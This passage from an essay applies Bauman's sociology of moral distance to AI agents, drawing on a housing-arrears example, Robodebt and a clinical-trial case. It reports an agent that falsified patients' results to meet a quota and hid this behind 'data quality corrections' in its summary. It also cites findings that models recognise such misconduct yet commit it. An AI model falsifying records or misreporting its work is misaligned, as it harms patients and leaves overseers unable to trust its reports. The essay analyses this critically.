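The strongest argument that agents lengthen the chain is that they remove witnesses. Under the old system, someone at the housing company would have called the tenant, heard about the bankrupt employer and perhaps waited two months. Now the manager learns about the tenant only as part of a total. Approving each of the 400 referrals, at two minutes each, would take the manager more than thirteen hours, so she has a good reason to switch approvals off. The agents also add steps that she cannot easily follow, because one program's output becomes another's instruction.

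However, the agents replace a whole department, and one identifiable person set their target. She can't blame the letters section because there isn't one. Responsibility can be free-floating, in Bauman's sense, only if several people can pass it around, and the housing company has fewer of them. Some remain, because other people developed the model, sold the system and connected it to the debt collector, but each is easier to name than whoever started a practice that grew over years in a large office.

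An agent may also see the whole task. Bauman's steel manager did not need to think about bombs, because nobody gave him that part of the work. A single agent can consider the tenant's letter, her payment history, the law and the target together, as no specialised clerk could. Unlike Robodebt's formula, it can also take account of facts that nobody put on a form. In the arrears example, this advantage largely disappeared when the first agent split the work, because the agent making referrals received only a list of unpaid accounts. A company could avoid this by giving each tenant's whole case to one agent.

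Seeing the whole task does not guarantee good conduct, however. The agent that rewrote the patients' results had the rules, the records and the target in front of it. Lack of information can't explain what happened, and the gas-van letters posed a similar problem for Bauman.

The best argument for agents is probably the records they can leave. A clerk's telephone call may leave only a line in a file, whereas a company can keep every message an agent sends and every command it runs. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could discourage some cheating. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* reports that Professor Anton van den Hengel told a Senate inquiry that one can ask a machine how biased it is and get a true answer, which one can't do with a person. A research centre told the same inquiry that even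 the largest companies struggle to correct bias in their systems.

But complete records are useful only if someone reads and can understand them. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the Royal Commission found that nobody could understand how the department had calculated the debts, because the notices gave no explanation. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports a review which found that only four of 23 Australian agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed that they did so.

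A log can also mislead. A supervisor who read only the agent's summary would be reassured by the line about "data quality corrections" and would miss the admission, in the earlier steps, that the 25 patients were above the limit. A log also can't show what the manager meant. If it contains only the instruction to cut arrears by a fifth, she can say she never wanted anyone to pursue a tenant whose employer had gone bankrupt, and nobody can prove otherwise.

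How far these arguments apply depends on how a company uses its agents. Suppose the agents settle 350 of the 400 accounts by agreement, and the company requires the manager to speak to each of the other 50 tenants before any referral. At fifteen minutes each, the calls would take her twelve and a half hours. The old department might never have had time for these calls, so the agents could bring the person who makes the decision closer to the people it affects. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that automation can improve "consistency, accuracy and transparency", but only when organisations do it well.

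Unless a company makes that kind of effort, the most likely change is that fewer people will be involved, especially people who deal with the person affected. The number of causal steps may rise or fall. In Bauman's terms the chain gets longer even if there are fewer steps, because he thought people held back when they perceived the harm and saw it as their own doing.

The organisations Bauman described needed thousands of clerks, so they had to find a way to get decent people to comply. An organisation that uses AI agents needs far fewer people to comply. The half of human agents who refused to cheat for money and the officials who warned about averaging were imperfect safeguards, but a company that replaces its staff with AI agents loses those safeguards without having to persuade anyone.

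### Whether an agent can have technical responsibility

The clinical-trial agent resembles Bauman's official in that it met its quota, kept its records in order and ignored the patients. A technical standard applies to it, because its user can measure whether it invited 50 people. But technical responsibility also requires someone to answer for the work. Bauman's official can lose his post, has to explain himself to his superior, and feels shame at poor work. An agent can produce an explanation, but its user can't dismiss or fine it in any sense that matters to the user's victims, and nobody has shown that it feels shame.

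Bauman's theory also says that an official's moral concern moves from people to the work. Applying this to a model would require showing that the model had such a concern in the first place. In a result that might seem relevant, Li and colleagues found that models asked to assess their own completed runs often rated what they had done to reach a target as unethical. A person who behaved like this would have known the act was wrong and done it anyway.

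For a model, a simpler explanation is that its training may not have reliably connected judging whether a run was ethical with choosing actions to meet a target. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model has anything like a conscience that the target overrode. But the experiment does show that a model can recognise misconduct and still commit it, so a company can't rely on an agent's good answers in an ethics test.

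An agent that reliably declines to falsify records can protect patients as well as a conscientious nurse would, and it should count as a point of refusal. The distinction between declining and acting responsibly matters in practice when the agent does falsify the records. The patients then need someone who can apologise, compensate them and change the system, and the agent can do none of these on its own authority.

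Technical responsibility in Bauman's sense therefore belongs to the people around the agent. The housing manager may judge her work by whether the arrears fell. The company that sold her the system may judge its work by whether customers renew, and the model's developers may judge theirs by whether users like the results. Each can do well by that standard while the tenant's letter goes unread. The developers are in much the same position as Bauman's steel supplier, because their product can serve almost any purpose. But they can test how it behaves under pressure before they sell it, which a steel supplier can't do in the same way.

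Putting all the blame on the manager would be unfair and might make her another of Elish's moral crumple zones. If the seller had assured her that the agents would refer nobody in hardship to a collector, and she had no reason to doubt it, much of the responsibility for the referral would pass to the seller. She would still be responsible for choosing a target that counted only money and for never asking what the agents had done to meet it.
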